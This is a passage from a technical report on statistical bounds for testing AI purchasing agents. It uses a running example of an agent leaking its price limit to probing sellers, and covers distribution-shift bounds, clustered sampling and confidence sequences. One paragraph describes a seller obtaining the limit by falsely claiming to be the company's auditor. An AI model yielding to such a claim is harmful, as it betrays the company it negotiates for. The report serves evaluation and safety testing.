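When this law is applied to counterparties, the correlation ρ may change as the population grows. Suppose the company recruits 400 sellers through the same channel in a market of 10,000 and in one of 100,000, and both markets have the deployment mix. The error is 3 points in each, but ρ changes from about −0.10 in the smaller market to about −0.03 in the larger one. Population size affects the error only if the selection process keeps ρ the same, which Meng states as a condition of the law.

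#### Why testers cannot estimate the correlation from the sample

Every seller in the test has R = 1, so the test data contain no direct information about how R varies with v. Meng notes that this is unavoidable. If a tester could estimate ρ from the sample, the identity would give the actual error, and the tester could correct any biased sample without knowing anything about how the selection worked.

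The correlation can be measured once the truth is known. Meng compared voting intentions in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large US survey, with the results of the 2016 presidential election. He estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. He suggests using correlations from past elections to set a plausible range for the correlation in the next one.

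A company could do something similar if it can measure leaks in use. It could compare an earlier agent's test average with that agent's leak rate after launch to learn how much its recruitment of sellers had biased the test result. Applying this to a new agent requires a bridge assumption that the same recruitment bias affects both agents in about the same way. That could easily be false, because v(c) depends on the agent as well as the seller.

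### Epsilon-representative samples in learning theory

Learning theory defines a representative sample for many functions at once. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) calls a sample *ε-representative* for a class of functions and a distribution if, for every function in the class, the sample average is within ε of the mean under the distribution. In the seller test, each version of the purchasing agent has its own function v. A sample of sellers is 0.05-representative for a thousand versions if, for every version, the leak rate in the sample is within 5 percentage points of the rate in the population.

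They also calculate how many draws make this likely. If the class contains k functions with values between 0 and 1, a sample is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of independent draws is at least:

ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

The calculation combines a concentration inequality for each function, of the kind the next section covers, with the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, one agent requires 738 sellers and a thousand agents require 2,120. The required sample grows less than threefold because it depends on k only through its logarithm.

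A tester who fixes a single agent before the test needs only the version with k = 1. The uniform version is needed when the test results influence which agent the company deploys. Suppose a company writes 1,000 variants of its instructions, all with a true leak rate of 2.8%, and tries each in one negotiation with each of 60 sellers. About 18% of the variants would show no leaks, and the company would probably choose one of those. Its measured rate of zero would be very weak evidence of its true rate, because the company chose it for that low measurement. A bound that holds for all 1,000 variants at once also holds for the chosen one. The same applies if the company measures many quantities on the same sellers and reports whichever looks best.

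None of this reduces the representativeness error. In this literature, an "ε-representative" sample is one with a small sampling error for every function in the class. The definition can be applied to any distribution, but the guarantee on sample size covers only the distribution the sample was drawn from. In the seller test, for example, a large enough sample from E would almost certainly be 0.01-representative for E but would still be 3 points off for D.

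An exercise in the same book extends a related bound to samples whose members come from several distributions, in which case the bound applies to the average of those distributions. If a company recruits half its sellers at trade fairs and half from an online marketplace, its result applies to an even mixture of the two sources, whatever share each has in deployment.

### Total variation between test and deployment

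A tester who cannot calculate M(D) − M(E) may still be able to bound it by bounding how much D and E differ. The *total variation distance* measures this difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For the seller mixes it is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30, which is also the share of negotiations that would have to change type to turn the test mix into the deployment mix.

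Each negotiation that changes type alters v by at most 1, because v lies between 0 and 1. The representativeness error is therefore at most the total variation distance, here 30 percentage points. The bound allows a deployment leak rate of up to 32.8%, far above the true 5.8%, because it covers the case where the agent never leaks to the sellers who disappear from the mix and always leaks to those who replace them.

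Knowing the range of v makes the bound much tighter. Since the differences in share sum to zero, a tester can subtract the lowest value of v from every seller's value without changing the error. The resulting values lie between zero and the range, so the error is at most the total variation distance times the range. In the example this is 0.30 × 14 points = 4.2 points, so the deployment rate is at most 7.0%. The true error is smaller because a third of the negotiations that change type go to hard-bargaining sellers, whose leak rate is only 2 points above that of easygoing ones.

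However, the range has to cover the whole deployment class, and the test measures only the range among the tested sellers. If one untested seller can extract the price limit every time, the range is 99 points and the bound on the error returns to almost 30 points. A tester who states the range is therefore making a claim about the worst counterparty in the class.

#### The discrepancy term for self-modifying agents

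Two papers from 2026 include a term for representativeness error in their guarantees. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system adopts a modified agent if that agent performs well enough on a set of validation tasks. Tasks in that paper correspond to counterparties in this report.

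The discrepancy between evaluation and deployment is the largest difference between an agent's expected reward on the two task distributions, taken over the current agent and every successor the system might adopt. It covers every possible successor because nobody knows in advance which one the system will adopt. The discrepancy therefore bounds the representativeness error for all these agents at once, as an ε-representative sample does for the sampling error. The total variation distance between the two task distributions limits the discrepancy without requiring a list of the agents, because it depends only on the tasks.

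The discrepancy enters their guarantee twice, once for the current agent and once for its successor. When a company uses a test to compare two versions of an agent and the discrepancy can be as large as 1 point, the old version may be 1 point better in deployment than in the test and the new version 1 point worse. A measured improvement of 1.5 points would then not show that the new version is better in use, even with no sampling error. The doubling assumes the worst case, and the errors may partly cancel if the two versions respond to sellers in similar ways.

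#### The fidelity term for generated test data

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which a model's owner does most of the testing and an auditor checks a small part of it. They compare audits that use data collected from a real population with audits that use data from a public generator. To distinguish rates that differ by a gap g, an auditor generally needs a number of real samples proportional to 1/g², but only about 1/g calls to a generator. For a gap of 1 percentage point, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 real samples or 100 generator calls.

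A certificate obtained on generated data covers only the generated distribution. If someone can independently justify an upper bound τ on the total variation distance between generated and real data, a rate certified to within ε on the generated data is correct to within ε + τ on the real population. For example, if a company certifies its agent's leak rate against artificial sellers to within 1 percentage point, and the total variation distance to real sellers is at most 0.05, the certified rate is correct for real sellers to within 6 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues state that their protocols do not supply τ, and that establishing it is a separate problem that may require many samples or further assumptions.

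They also show that rates within a small group are much more sensitive to a mismatch. If a group makes up at least a share β of the generated data, their limit on the change in its rate is 2τ/(β − τ). For a group with a 10% share and a τ of 0.02, this is 50 points. The limit is loose, since altering 2% of all cases can change a rate calculated over 10% of them by at most 20 points, but even that is ten times the limit for the overall rate. A company that wants to certify its leak rate only among probing sellers therefore needs a much closer match between test and deployment than one that certifies only the overall rate.

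### Differences between and within seller types

The distance of 0.30 comes from comparing shares of seller types. Comparing individual sellers can give a much larger distance. If the agent will never meet any of the 60 tested sellers again, D and E have no seller in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The bound is then useless, even if the new sellers behave exactly like the old ones.

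A *partition bound* avoids this by sorting counterparties into groups, called cells, and treating differences between and within cells separately. Cai and colleagues prove a version for tasks. If no agent's expected reward varies by more than ζ within any cell, the discrepancy is at most ζ plus the total variation distance between the cell shares. Suppose leak probabilities differ by at most 1 point among easygoing sellers, 2 among hard-bargaining sellers and 6 among probing sellers. Then ζ is 6 points, the largest of these, and the bound is 6 + 30 = 36 points.

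This number is large because the bound has to hold for every agent that meets the condition, and so makes no use of the leak rates that the test measured. A bound for one fixed agent can use them. Its representativeness error is the sum of two parts:

- the error from the mix, which is the sum over types of the difference in share times the type's leak rate under E (3.0 points here);
- the error within types, which is the sum over types of the share in D times the difference between the type's leak rates under D and under E.

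The difference within a type cannot exceed the variation among its sellers. The within-type part of the error is therefore at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 points, which limits the total error to 5.8 points and the deployment leak rate to 8.6%. Probing sellers account for almost two thirds of the 2.8 points, so a company that wants a tighter limit should start by splitting that group, perhaps into amateurs and professional negotiators.

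Finer cells reduce the variation within each cell but leave the tester with more shares to estimate. Cai and colleagues give a margin of error for the total variation distance between cell shares when a tester has independent draws from both distributions. With 1,000 draws from each and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14 for three cells and 0.26 for thirty. The tester has to fix the cells before looking at the data.

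More draws do not reduce the variation within cells. Cai and colleagues treat it as a separate condition, which the cell frequencies cannot confirm. In the seller test, the six probing sellers might all have leak probabilities close to 15% while an untested professional has a leak probability of 60%. The cells and their shares would be the same, but the limit of 6 points would be false.

### When v changes smoothly with behaviour

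Sorting sellers into types treats two sellers on either side of a boundary as entirely different, however similar they are. An alternative is to measure how much sellers differ in behaviour and assume that similar sellers get similar results. Let d(c, c′) be the distance between sellers c and c′. The assumption, called *Lipschitz continuity*, is that v(c) and v(c′) differ by at most L × d(c, c′) for some constant L.

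To derive a bound, pair each negotiation in deployment with one in the test, so that the pairs use up both mixes exactly. The representativeness error is the average difference in v across the pairs, which is at most L times the average distance across the pairs. This is true for every way of forming the pairs, so the best bound comes from the pairing with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the *Wasserstein distance* W(D, E), and the bound is:

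|M(D) − M(E)| ≤ L × W(D, E)

Suppose the company measures behaviour by the percentage of a seller's messages that ask about the buyer's budget. This is 0% for easygoing sellers, 10% for hard-bargaining sellers and 50% for probing sellers. The leak rate rises by 2 points over the first 10 percentage points of this scale and by 12 points over the next 40. The steepest slope is 0.3 points of leak rate per percentage point of messages, so L = 0.3. Turning the test mix into the deployment mix requires moving 10% of negotiations a distance of 10 and 20% a distance of 50, an average distance of 11 across all negotiations. The error is therefore at most 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 points, close to the true error of 3.0 points.

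This approach also works when every seller is new. If the deployment mix otherwise matched the test mix, and each new seller was within 2 percentage points of a tested counterpart, the error would be at most 0.6 points.

The weak point is L, because tested sellers can show only that it is at least 0.3, and a steeper change may lie between or beyond them. In Liu's example, a seller who claims to be the company's auditor may obtain the price limit at once. That seller differs from a harmless one by a single sentence, so any distance based on general style would place them close together. Language-model agents can react strongly to small changes in wording, which makes the smoothness assumption less plausible for them than for many physical systems. A company could choose a distance that treats a claim of authority as a large difference, but only if it already knows that such claims matter.

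*Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) provides theoretical support for smoothness in a restricted setting. It describes each member of a cooperating team by a vector of capabilities, such as speed or accuracy, and assumes that rewards and changes in the environment depend linearly on those capabilities. If a substitute's capabilities differ from the original member's by at most ε in each component, the best value the team can achieve changes by at most a constant times ε times that member's influence. When a policy that is optimal for one team is used with a similar team, it falls short of the best possible policy for that team by at most a constant times the difference between the teams. This second result is closer to the case of a fixed agent that meets a new counterparty.

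The constants can be very large. Mahajan and colleagues discount future rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99 their constant includes a factor of about 101. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value of a policy cannot exceed 100, so the bound may be uninformative unless the two teams are almost identical. The result is also hard to transfer to the seller test, because the sellers are not teammates and one who wants the price limit will look for the input at which the agent's behaviour changes abruptly. The result gives a reason to expect smoothness when outcomes depend on a few measurable abilities, but much less reason when they depend on what someone says.

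### Limiting how much more common a seller can be

A tester who does not know D may still be willing to assume an upper limit on the *density ratio* D(c)/E(c), which is how many times as common a kind of seller is in deployment as in the test. The ratio is 0.57, 1.5 and 3 for the three types. Suppose the company knows only that it is never above 3.

The highest leak rate consistent with this assumption occurs if deployment gives triple weight to the sellers with the highest v(c). Their tripled weights reach 100% once they include a third of the test distribution. The deployment rate is therefore at most the mean of v over the worst third of E. In the example, that third consists of all the probing sellers (10% of E), all the hard-bargaining sellers (20%) and a few easygoing ones (3.3%):

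(10 × 15% + 20 × 3% + 3.3 × 1%) / 33.3 = 6.4%

Finance uses the same quantity, under the name conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, to describe the average loss in the worst cases.

The company doesn't have to predict which sellers will become more common. The limit of 6.4% applies to every deployment distribution with a ratio of at most 3, so it would survive many changes in the market. The bound also makes no assumption about the highest possible v(c), as long as the tester can estimate the average of the worst third. Its value depends heavily on the ratio, though:

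| Largest density ratio | Part of E that sets the limit | Limit on the deployment leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2.8% |
| 2 | Worst half | 4.6% |
| 3 | Worst third | 6.4% |
| 5 | Worst fifth | 9.0% |
| 10 | Worst tenth | 15.0% |

A tester who knows the ratio's standard deviation, and not only its maximum, can use a different bound. By the same algebra as in Meng's identity, the representativeness error equals the correlation between the ratio and v, times the standard deviation of the ratio, times the standard deviation of v, all calculated under E. In the example these are 0.95, 0.76 and 4.14 points. The correlation cannot exceed 1, so the error is at most 0.76 × 4.14, or about 3.2 points. The tester can get the standard deviation of v from the test but needs another source for that of the ratio.

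A finite density ratio implies overlap, since a seller with no chance of entering the test has an infinite ratio. If the company believes a small part of deployment lies outside the test, it can allow for that part separately. Suppose 2% of negotiations involve sellers who could never have entered the test, and the ratio is at most 3 for the rest. In the worst case the agent always leaks to these sellers, and the limit becomes 0.98 × 6.4% + 2%, or about 8.3%.

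In some deployments a company could enforce the limit on the ratio instead of assuming it. If it can recognise probing sellers during a negotiation, it could send some of them to human buyers whenever they reach 30% of the agent's negotiations. Their share would then stay within three times the 10% in the test. The mix of sellers within the group could still change, for example if a growing proportion were professional negotiators, so the company would still need to assume that the probing sellers the agent meets in deployment resemble those in the test.

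### Why the test data cannot supply the missing numbers

The table compares the bounds for the running example, ignoring sampling error. The partition bound allows the leak probability to vary among sellers of the same type, while the other figures assume it does not, so the partition bound's higher limit does not make it a worse method.

| Method | What the tester must know besides the test results | Limit on the error | Limit on the deployment leak rate |
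|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The distance between D and E | 30 points | 32.8% |
| Total variation times range | The same distance, and the lowest and highest v(c) in the deployment class | 4.2 points | 7.0% |
| Partition | Each type's share in D, and the largest variation of v within each type | 5.8 points | 8.6% |
| Wasserstein | A behavioural distance, the constant L, and W(D, E) | 3.3 points | 6.1% |
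| Density ratio | The largest value of D(c)/E(c) | 3.6 points | 6.4% |
| Exact calculation | Each type's share in D, with no variation within types | 3.0 points | 5.8% |

All the methods require information about D, about sellers outside the test, or both. The reason resembles Liu's argument about policies, except that here the agent stays the same and the market varies. A company could run the same test before entering a market with the same mix of sellers as the test, where the leak rate would be 2.8%, or one with 90% probing sellers, where it would be at least 13.6%. Any limit on the leak rate derived from the test data alone must be either false in the second market or too high to be useful in the first.

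Information about D can come from purchase records, a small random sample of real negotiations, or rules about who may deal with the agent. Information about untested sellers, such as L or the variation within a type, is harder to obtain because it concerns how the agent would respond to parties it has not met. Information can also arrive too late. Cai and colleagues consider the possibility that the tasks change once a new agent is in use, and note that observations made after the change cannot provide the bound needed before deciding whether to adopt the agent. Likewise, a company may learn its true mix of sellers only from negotiations in which the agent has already risked leaking its price limit.

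### The violation share and the worst counterparty

These bounds are for the mean of v, but most also apply to the violation share when it weights sellers by D. To apply them, the tester replaces v(c) with a function that is 1 if v(c) exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a 10% threshold, only probing sellers exceed it, so the violation share is 10% under E and 30% under D.

By total variation, the share in deployment is at most 10% + 30% = 40%. Multiplying by the range does not tighten this bound, because the new function has a range of 1 whenever both kinds of seller exist. A density ratio of at most 3 gives a bound of 3 × 10% = 30%, which equals the true share in this case. The simple form of the Wasserstein bound no longer applies, because the new function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Its values for two sellers with leak probabilities of 9.9% and 10.1% differ by 1, however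 similar the sellers' behaviour is.

The highest v(c) in the deployment class does not depend on D, so a small total variation distance does not bound it. A finite density ratio guarantees that the seller with the highest v(c) could have been drawn for the test, but the company may never have drawn that seller.

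## Confidence bounds when counterparties are drawn at random

If the company draws its test sellers at random from the deployment distribution, or limits its claims to the distribution it did draw from, only sampling error remains. Probability theory can bound that error without any assumption about how sellers behave. The running example keeps its test mix, so the bounds below apply to the mean leak rate under E, whose true value is 2.8%.

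### The seller as the sampling unit

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. If n independent measurements all lie between 0 and 1 and have average A, then with confidence 1 − δ their expected value is at most:

A + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A company that treats its 3,000 negotiations as independent measurements would add 2.2 percentage points to the measured leak rate of 2.8% and report a bound of 5.0%. If it uses the 60 sellers' individual leak rates as its measurements, it has to add 15.8 points, and the bound is 18.6%.

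Only the 18.6% bound is valid, because negotiations with the same seller share that seller's v(c) and so are not independent. The 5.0% bound is also below the deployment rate of 5.8%, but that comparison mixes the mistake of treating negotiations as independent with the mismatch between E and D. The mistake is clearer in a market without that mismatch. Suppose 3% of sellers always obtain the price limit and the rest never do. A random sample of 60 contains none of these dangerous sellers in 16% of tests. In those tests, all 3,000 negotiations are clean and the company reports a bound of 2.2%, below the true rate of 3%, so its "95%" bound is wrong 16% of the time. The tighter Clopper–Pearson bound, described below, would be wrong 46% of the time if applied to the 3,000 negotiations, because it would also be too low whenever the sample contained exactly one dangerous seller.

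*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, traces the term for this error, *pseudoreplication*, to Hurlbert. It recommends averaging the repeated measurements of each item before further analysis. For the seller test, that means calculating one leak rate per seller.

The variance of the test average shows how much the repeated negotiations contribute:

Var(A) = (1/n) × [Var(v) + W/m]

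Here Var(v) is the variance of v(c) between sellers, and W is the mean across sellers of v(c) × (1 − v(c)), which is the variance of a single negotiation's outcome with seller c. In the example, Var(v) is 0.0017 and W is 0.0255. Dividing W by the 50 negotiations gives 0.0005, which is less than a third of Var(v), so most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of sellers.

The *design effect*, which GYROval attributes to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, compares this variance with that of the same number of independent negotiations:

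design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In this formula ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between sellers, Var(v)/(Var(v) + W), and is unrelated to Meng's correlation. Here ρ is only 0.063, but multiplying it by 49 and adding 1 gives a design effect of 4.1. The 3,000 negotiations therefore give about as much precision as 730 negotiations, each with a different seller.

The same problem affects benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text, or put one question to a model many times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats benchmark questions as random draws from a much larger imagined population. It reports that standard errors that account for clusters of related questions can be more than three times as large as naive ones, a design effect above nine. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now includes this correction.

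With a fixed number of negotiations, it is better to spread them over more sellers:

| Sellers | Negotiations with each | Standard deviation of the test average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0.61 points |
| 300 | 10 | 0.38 points |
| 1,500 | 2 | 0.31 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.30 points |

If recruiting a seller costs as much as R negotiations, the variance for a given budget is lowest when m is √(R × W/Var(v)). With R = 20, the best m is about 17. For the price of 60 sellers with 50 negotiations each, the company could test 113 sellers with 17 each, which would reduce the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.53 points.

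### Many personas on a few base models

A company that can't recruit enough real sellers may write 60 seller personas and run them on three language models. The habits that personas on the same model share add another level of clustering. If G models each run the same number of personas, the variance becomes:

Var(A) = V₁/G + V₂/n + W/(nm)

V₁ is the variance between models and V₂ the variance between personas on the same model. If each accounts for half of Var(v) in the example, then with three models the standard deviation of the test average is 1.8 points instead of 0.6, and the 60 personas give about as much precision as seven independently drawn sellers. Writing 6,000 personas would reduce the standard deviation only to 1.7 points, because the first term depends only on the number of models.

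Estimating V₁ from three models is also unreliable. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual cluster-adjusted standard errors. It estimates that nominal 5% tests have a real error rate of 8% to 12% when a study compares 11 to 20 models.

Whether the models count as a random sample depends on the claim. If real sellers use exactly these three models, in known proportions, the company has covered every model and the V₁ term disappears. If the three stand in for dozens of models that sellers might use, the sample size at that level is three, and Hoeffding's inequality with n = 3 would add 71 points to the measured rate. GYROval cites work by Abadie and colleagues for the underlying principle that the need for clustering depends on how the investigator sampled, not on whether correlation is present. A tester who picked three popular models by hand did not sample at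 random, so the variance formula does not describe the error from that choice.

### Upper bounds on the mean

Hoeffding's bound is high because it allows for the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have. Low leak rates rule out such a large variance. Hoeffding also proved a sharper version, which takes as its upper bound the largest q that satisfies:

n × [A ln(A/q) + (1 − A) ln((1 − A)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln(1/δ)

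This needs no further assumptions and lowers the bound for 60 sellers from 18.6% to 11.3%.

An *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the variance that the sellers' leak rates show in the test. In one standard version, with S² as the sample variance, the mean is at most:

A + √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The square root is small when sellers have similar leak rates. The last term allows for the chance that the sample has missed rare sellers with high rates, and it shrinks faster as n grows. If S² is 0.0022, its expected value in the example, the three bounds compare as follows:

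| Sellers tested | Hoeffding | Sharper Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18.6% | 11.3% | 19.0% |
| 600 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 6,000 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

With 60 sellers, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 14.6 points, which cancels the benefit of the low variance. The company should choose its method before it sees the results, since picking the lowest of several 95% bounds gives less than 95% confidence.

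The *Clopper–Pearson* bound applies to independent yes-or-no outcomes. If k of n outcomes are leaks, the bound is the leak probability at which k or fewer leaks would occur with probability δ. The company can't apply it to all 3,000 negotiations, but it could pick one negotiation at random from each seller before looking at the results. This gives 60 independent outcomes, each a leak with probability equal to the mean of v under E. Two leaks among the 60 would give an upper bound of 10.1%, far below the ordinary Hoeffding bound on the full data. However, the bound depends on which negotiations the company picks, and repeating the draw until it contains no leaks would invalidate it.

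Many evaluations instead use the normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the average and gives 3.8% in the example. The approximation assumes that the average over sellers roughly follows a bell curve, which can fail badly when a few sellers cause most of the leaks. In the market where 3% of sellers always succeed, 16% of samples contain no leaks. In those samples, the average and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the calculated upper bound on the leak rate is also zero.

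*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for samples of fewer than a few hundred. For clustered questions, it uses simulated data in which performance varies between tasks. It also notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent data and that there appears to be no readily available non-Bayesian interval designed for this kind of clustering. For seller tests, the bounded methods in the table fill part of that gap because they need only the sellers to be independent, but they give wider margins.

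### Checking the results before the test ends

These bounds are valid when the company fixes the sample size in advance. A company that checks after every seller and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be wrong. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard on which evaluators watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it favoured an agent. When the agents did not differ, 61% of the evaluations still reported a difference.

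A *confidence sequence* avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, built so that with probability at least 95% they all contain the true value. The company can then stop whenever it likes, or continue after an unclear result.

Li and colleagues use two constructions. Their empirical Bernstein sequence is exact at every sample size but requires a known limit on the outcomes. If outcomes lie between −B and B, the half-width of its interval after t observations is never below:

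4B ln(2/α) / t

The error probability α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Leak rates have a range of 1, which corresponds to B = ½, so the half-width is at least 12.3 points after 60 sellers and 1.2 points after 600. The other construction is approximate, with a guarantee that becomes accurate as the sample grows. With σ as the standard deviation in the sample and r as a tuning constant fixed in advance, its half-width is:

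σ × √[2(tr² + 1)/(t²r²) × ln(√(tr² + 1)/α)]

For the 60 sellers, the half-width is about 1.8 points when r is set to make the interval narrowest at that sample size. An ordinary two-sided normal interval for a single look at the data would have a half-width of 1.2 points. The approximation has the same weakness in small samples as the ordinary normal interval.

AV-AIVAT is designed to shorten expensive evaluations in games such as poker, where luck hides differences in skill. It combines confidence sequences with AIVAT, an existing method that replaces part of the luck in each game with its expected value. AIVAT can do this for the cards and the evaluated agent's own random choices, because their probabilities are known, but not for the opponent's choices. Across 71,439 hands from 15 agent configurations, this correction reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. Without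 it, the approximate sequence needed a median of 74 times as many hands to reach a precision of one big blind (a standard poker bet). For the empirical Bernstein sequence, the ratio was only 1.37, because the limit on outcomes kept the interval wide.

In this setting both players stay fixed, so the interval covers the agent's expected result against one opponent, a single v(c). To get a confidence sequence for the mean over all sellers, the company has to draw a new seller at random for each observation and enter that seller's average. A correction like AIVAT's would then help much less, since it reduces only the variation within sellers. Removing that variation completely would lower the variance in the example by 23%.

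### How many clean sellers certify a violation share

Suppose the company can tell with certainty whether a seller's v(c) is above the threshold, and that a share s of sellers are. A random sample of n sellers contains none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If all n tested sellers are below the threshold, the company can exclude with 95% confidence every s for which this probability is 5% or less. To certify that the violation share is at most s, it therefore needs:

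n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

This *zero-failure rule* requires 59 clean sellers for a share of 5% and 299 for a share of 1%. A quick approximation is 3/s. If the company wants to pass an agent despite some violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the required sample:

| Violations allowed in the test | Sellers needed to certify 5% | Sellers needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
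| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to choose a row before testing. If it tests 59 sellers, finds one violation and then extends the test to 93, it gives the agent two chances to pass, and the confidence drops below 95%. The test certifies a share of sellers if each seller is equally likely to be drawn, or a share of negotiations if sellers are drawn in proportion to their business.

In practice, the company can only estimate each v(c). A seller who obtains no leak in 50 negotiations could still have a leak probability of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. (The deployment rate is also 5.8%, but this is a coincidence.) Sixty clean records therefore do not prove that all 60 sellers have leak probabilities below the 1% threshold.

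A small change to the zero-failure rule allows for this. A seller whose v(c) is above a threshold t has a clean record over m negotiations with probability at most (1 − t)ᵐ. Counting the chance that such sellers slip through, the 95% bound after n clean records is:

s ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (1 − (1 − t)ᵐ)

| Threshold on v(c) | Chance that a seller at the threshold has a clean record in 50 negotiations | Bound on the violation share after 60 clean records |
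|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 36% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 61% | 12.3% |

Fifty negotiations per seller are enough for a threshold of 10%, where noise barely affects the bound, but too few for a threshold of 1%.

Noise can also make a safe agent look dangerous. If every seller had a leak probability of 6%, none would exceed a threshold of 10%, yet about 8% would obtain six or more leaks in 50 negotiations. Counting the sellers with measured rates above 10% would suggest a violation share of about 8% when the true share is zero.

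### A random sample from 883,320 games

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) provides an unusually clear case of random sampling from a complete list. The paper examines how well AI agents with prompts based on economic theory predict human behaviour in unfamiliar games. Here the games correspond to sellers and the prediction method to the evaluated agent.

In each game, two people choose a whole number, earn points for the number itself, and may earn a bonus that depends on both choices. The games differ in six parameters, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Combining all the parameter values and removing duplicates gives 883,320 games, some cooperative and some competitive. Manning and Horton sampled 1,500 of these and assigned about three people, recruited online, to each. After exclusions set out in advance, 4,249 people and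 1,490 games remained.

Manning and Horton compared the probabilities that different methods gave to people's actual choices. On a geometric average, the theory-based agents gave these choices 1.54 times the probability that the same language model gave without special instructions, 1.48 times that given by an established model of strategic reasoning, and 1.38 times that given by game-theoretic equilibria. Probabilities of zero would make the measure infinite, so they assumed 20% random play for every method whose predictions did not already include some. The advantage persisted when they changed this percentage.

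Manning and Horton's variance formula has the same two parts as the one for sellers: variation between games, and noise within each game divided by the number of players. Precision depended mainly on the number of games, so three players per game were enough to estimate the average. The games did not need to resemble each other, because more variety would have widened the interval but not invalidated it. Manning and Horton had also fixed the theory-based agents months before creating the games, so they could not have tailored the agents to the sample.

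A mistake in handling duplicates made the sampling uneven. Seven of the eleven bonus rules ignore one of the six parameters, and each of these seven had a selection probability of about 8.6%, compared with about 4.3% under exact uniform sampling. Together they made up roughly 60% of the draw instead of 30%. Manning and Horton describe the unevenness as minor, and they report that the theory-based agents never did significantly worse than another method under any bonus rule. Their averages strictly apply only to the sampling distribution they used, but they could reweight the results to the uniform distribution because they know the selection probabilities.

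Manning and Horton also estimate the share of games in which the theory-based agents predict better, which resembles a violation share. Against the uninstructed model, it is 71.5%, reported with a Clopper–Pearson interval. With only one to five players per game, chance often decides which method appears better, which pulls the measured share towards 50%. Manning and Horton note this and consider the figure conservative. The interval is for the share of games in which the agents would appear better with so few players, not for the true share.

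A purchasing company could copy this design by listing combinations of seller tactics, goods and deadlines, drawing several hundred at random and negotiating a few times with each. The resulting bound would be valid for the whole list, but extending it to real sellers would require a separate argument. Similarly, Manning and Horton's sample supports claims about all 883,320 games but not about people unlike their online participants.

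### Predicting the next seller or the next market

A company about to deal with one new seller may care more about that seller than about the average. If the new seller is exchangeable with the 60 tested ones, the ranking argument behind the earlier 1-in-61 limit also bounds that seller's leak rate. With probability at least 58/61, or 95%, the rate over 50 negotiations will not exceed the third-highest rate in the test.

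This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the violation share. The 95% is an average over possible test samples, so with an unlucky sample, far more than 5% of future sellers might exceed the third-highest rate. At 95% confidence, the company can say only that at most 10.1% of sellers would exceed it. The interval also applies only to the quantity the test measured. In a synthetic experiment in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, prediction intervals of this type covered 94.98% of values of the measured quantity, but only 10.07% of values of a related quantity that the benchmark did not measure.

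*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from individual observations to whole *domains*, such as groups of people or, for a purchasing agent, separate markets. It examines how well a model fitted to data from one or more domains will predict in another. It assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst knows of no pattern that sets the new one apart. The domains can otherwise differ in any way, but a known trend over time would violate the assumption.

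The method fits the model on r of the n available domains, tests it on each of the others, and repeats this for every possible choice. If e is the upper τ-quantile of all the resulting errors, the error in a new domain is at most e with probability of at least:

τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

The reason is easiest to see when r = 1. With the new domain included, there are (n + 1) × n ordered pairs of a training and a test domain, and each is equally likely to be the pair of interest. The analyst has seen n × (n − 1) of them, a fraction (n − 1)/(n + 1). At least a share τ of the observed pairs have errors no higher than e, which gives the formula.

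The fraction limits the confidence that a small number of domains can support. A company that adjusts its agent in one market and has data from ten can reach at most 82% confidence, even if it uses the largest observed error as its bound. It would need 39 markets to reach 95%. More data from each market would not help in the same way. Andrews and colleagues note that additional domains make the estimate of the error distribution more precise, whereas more observations per domain change the quantity being estimated, from the error of a poorly fitted model to that of a well-fitted one.

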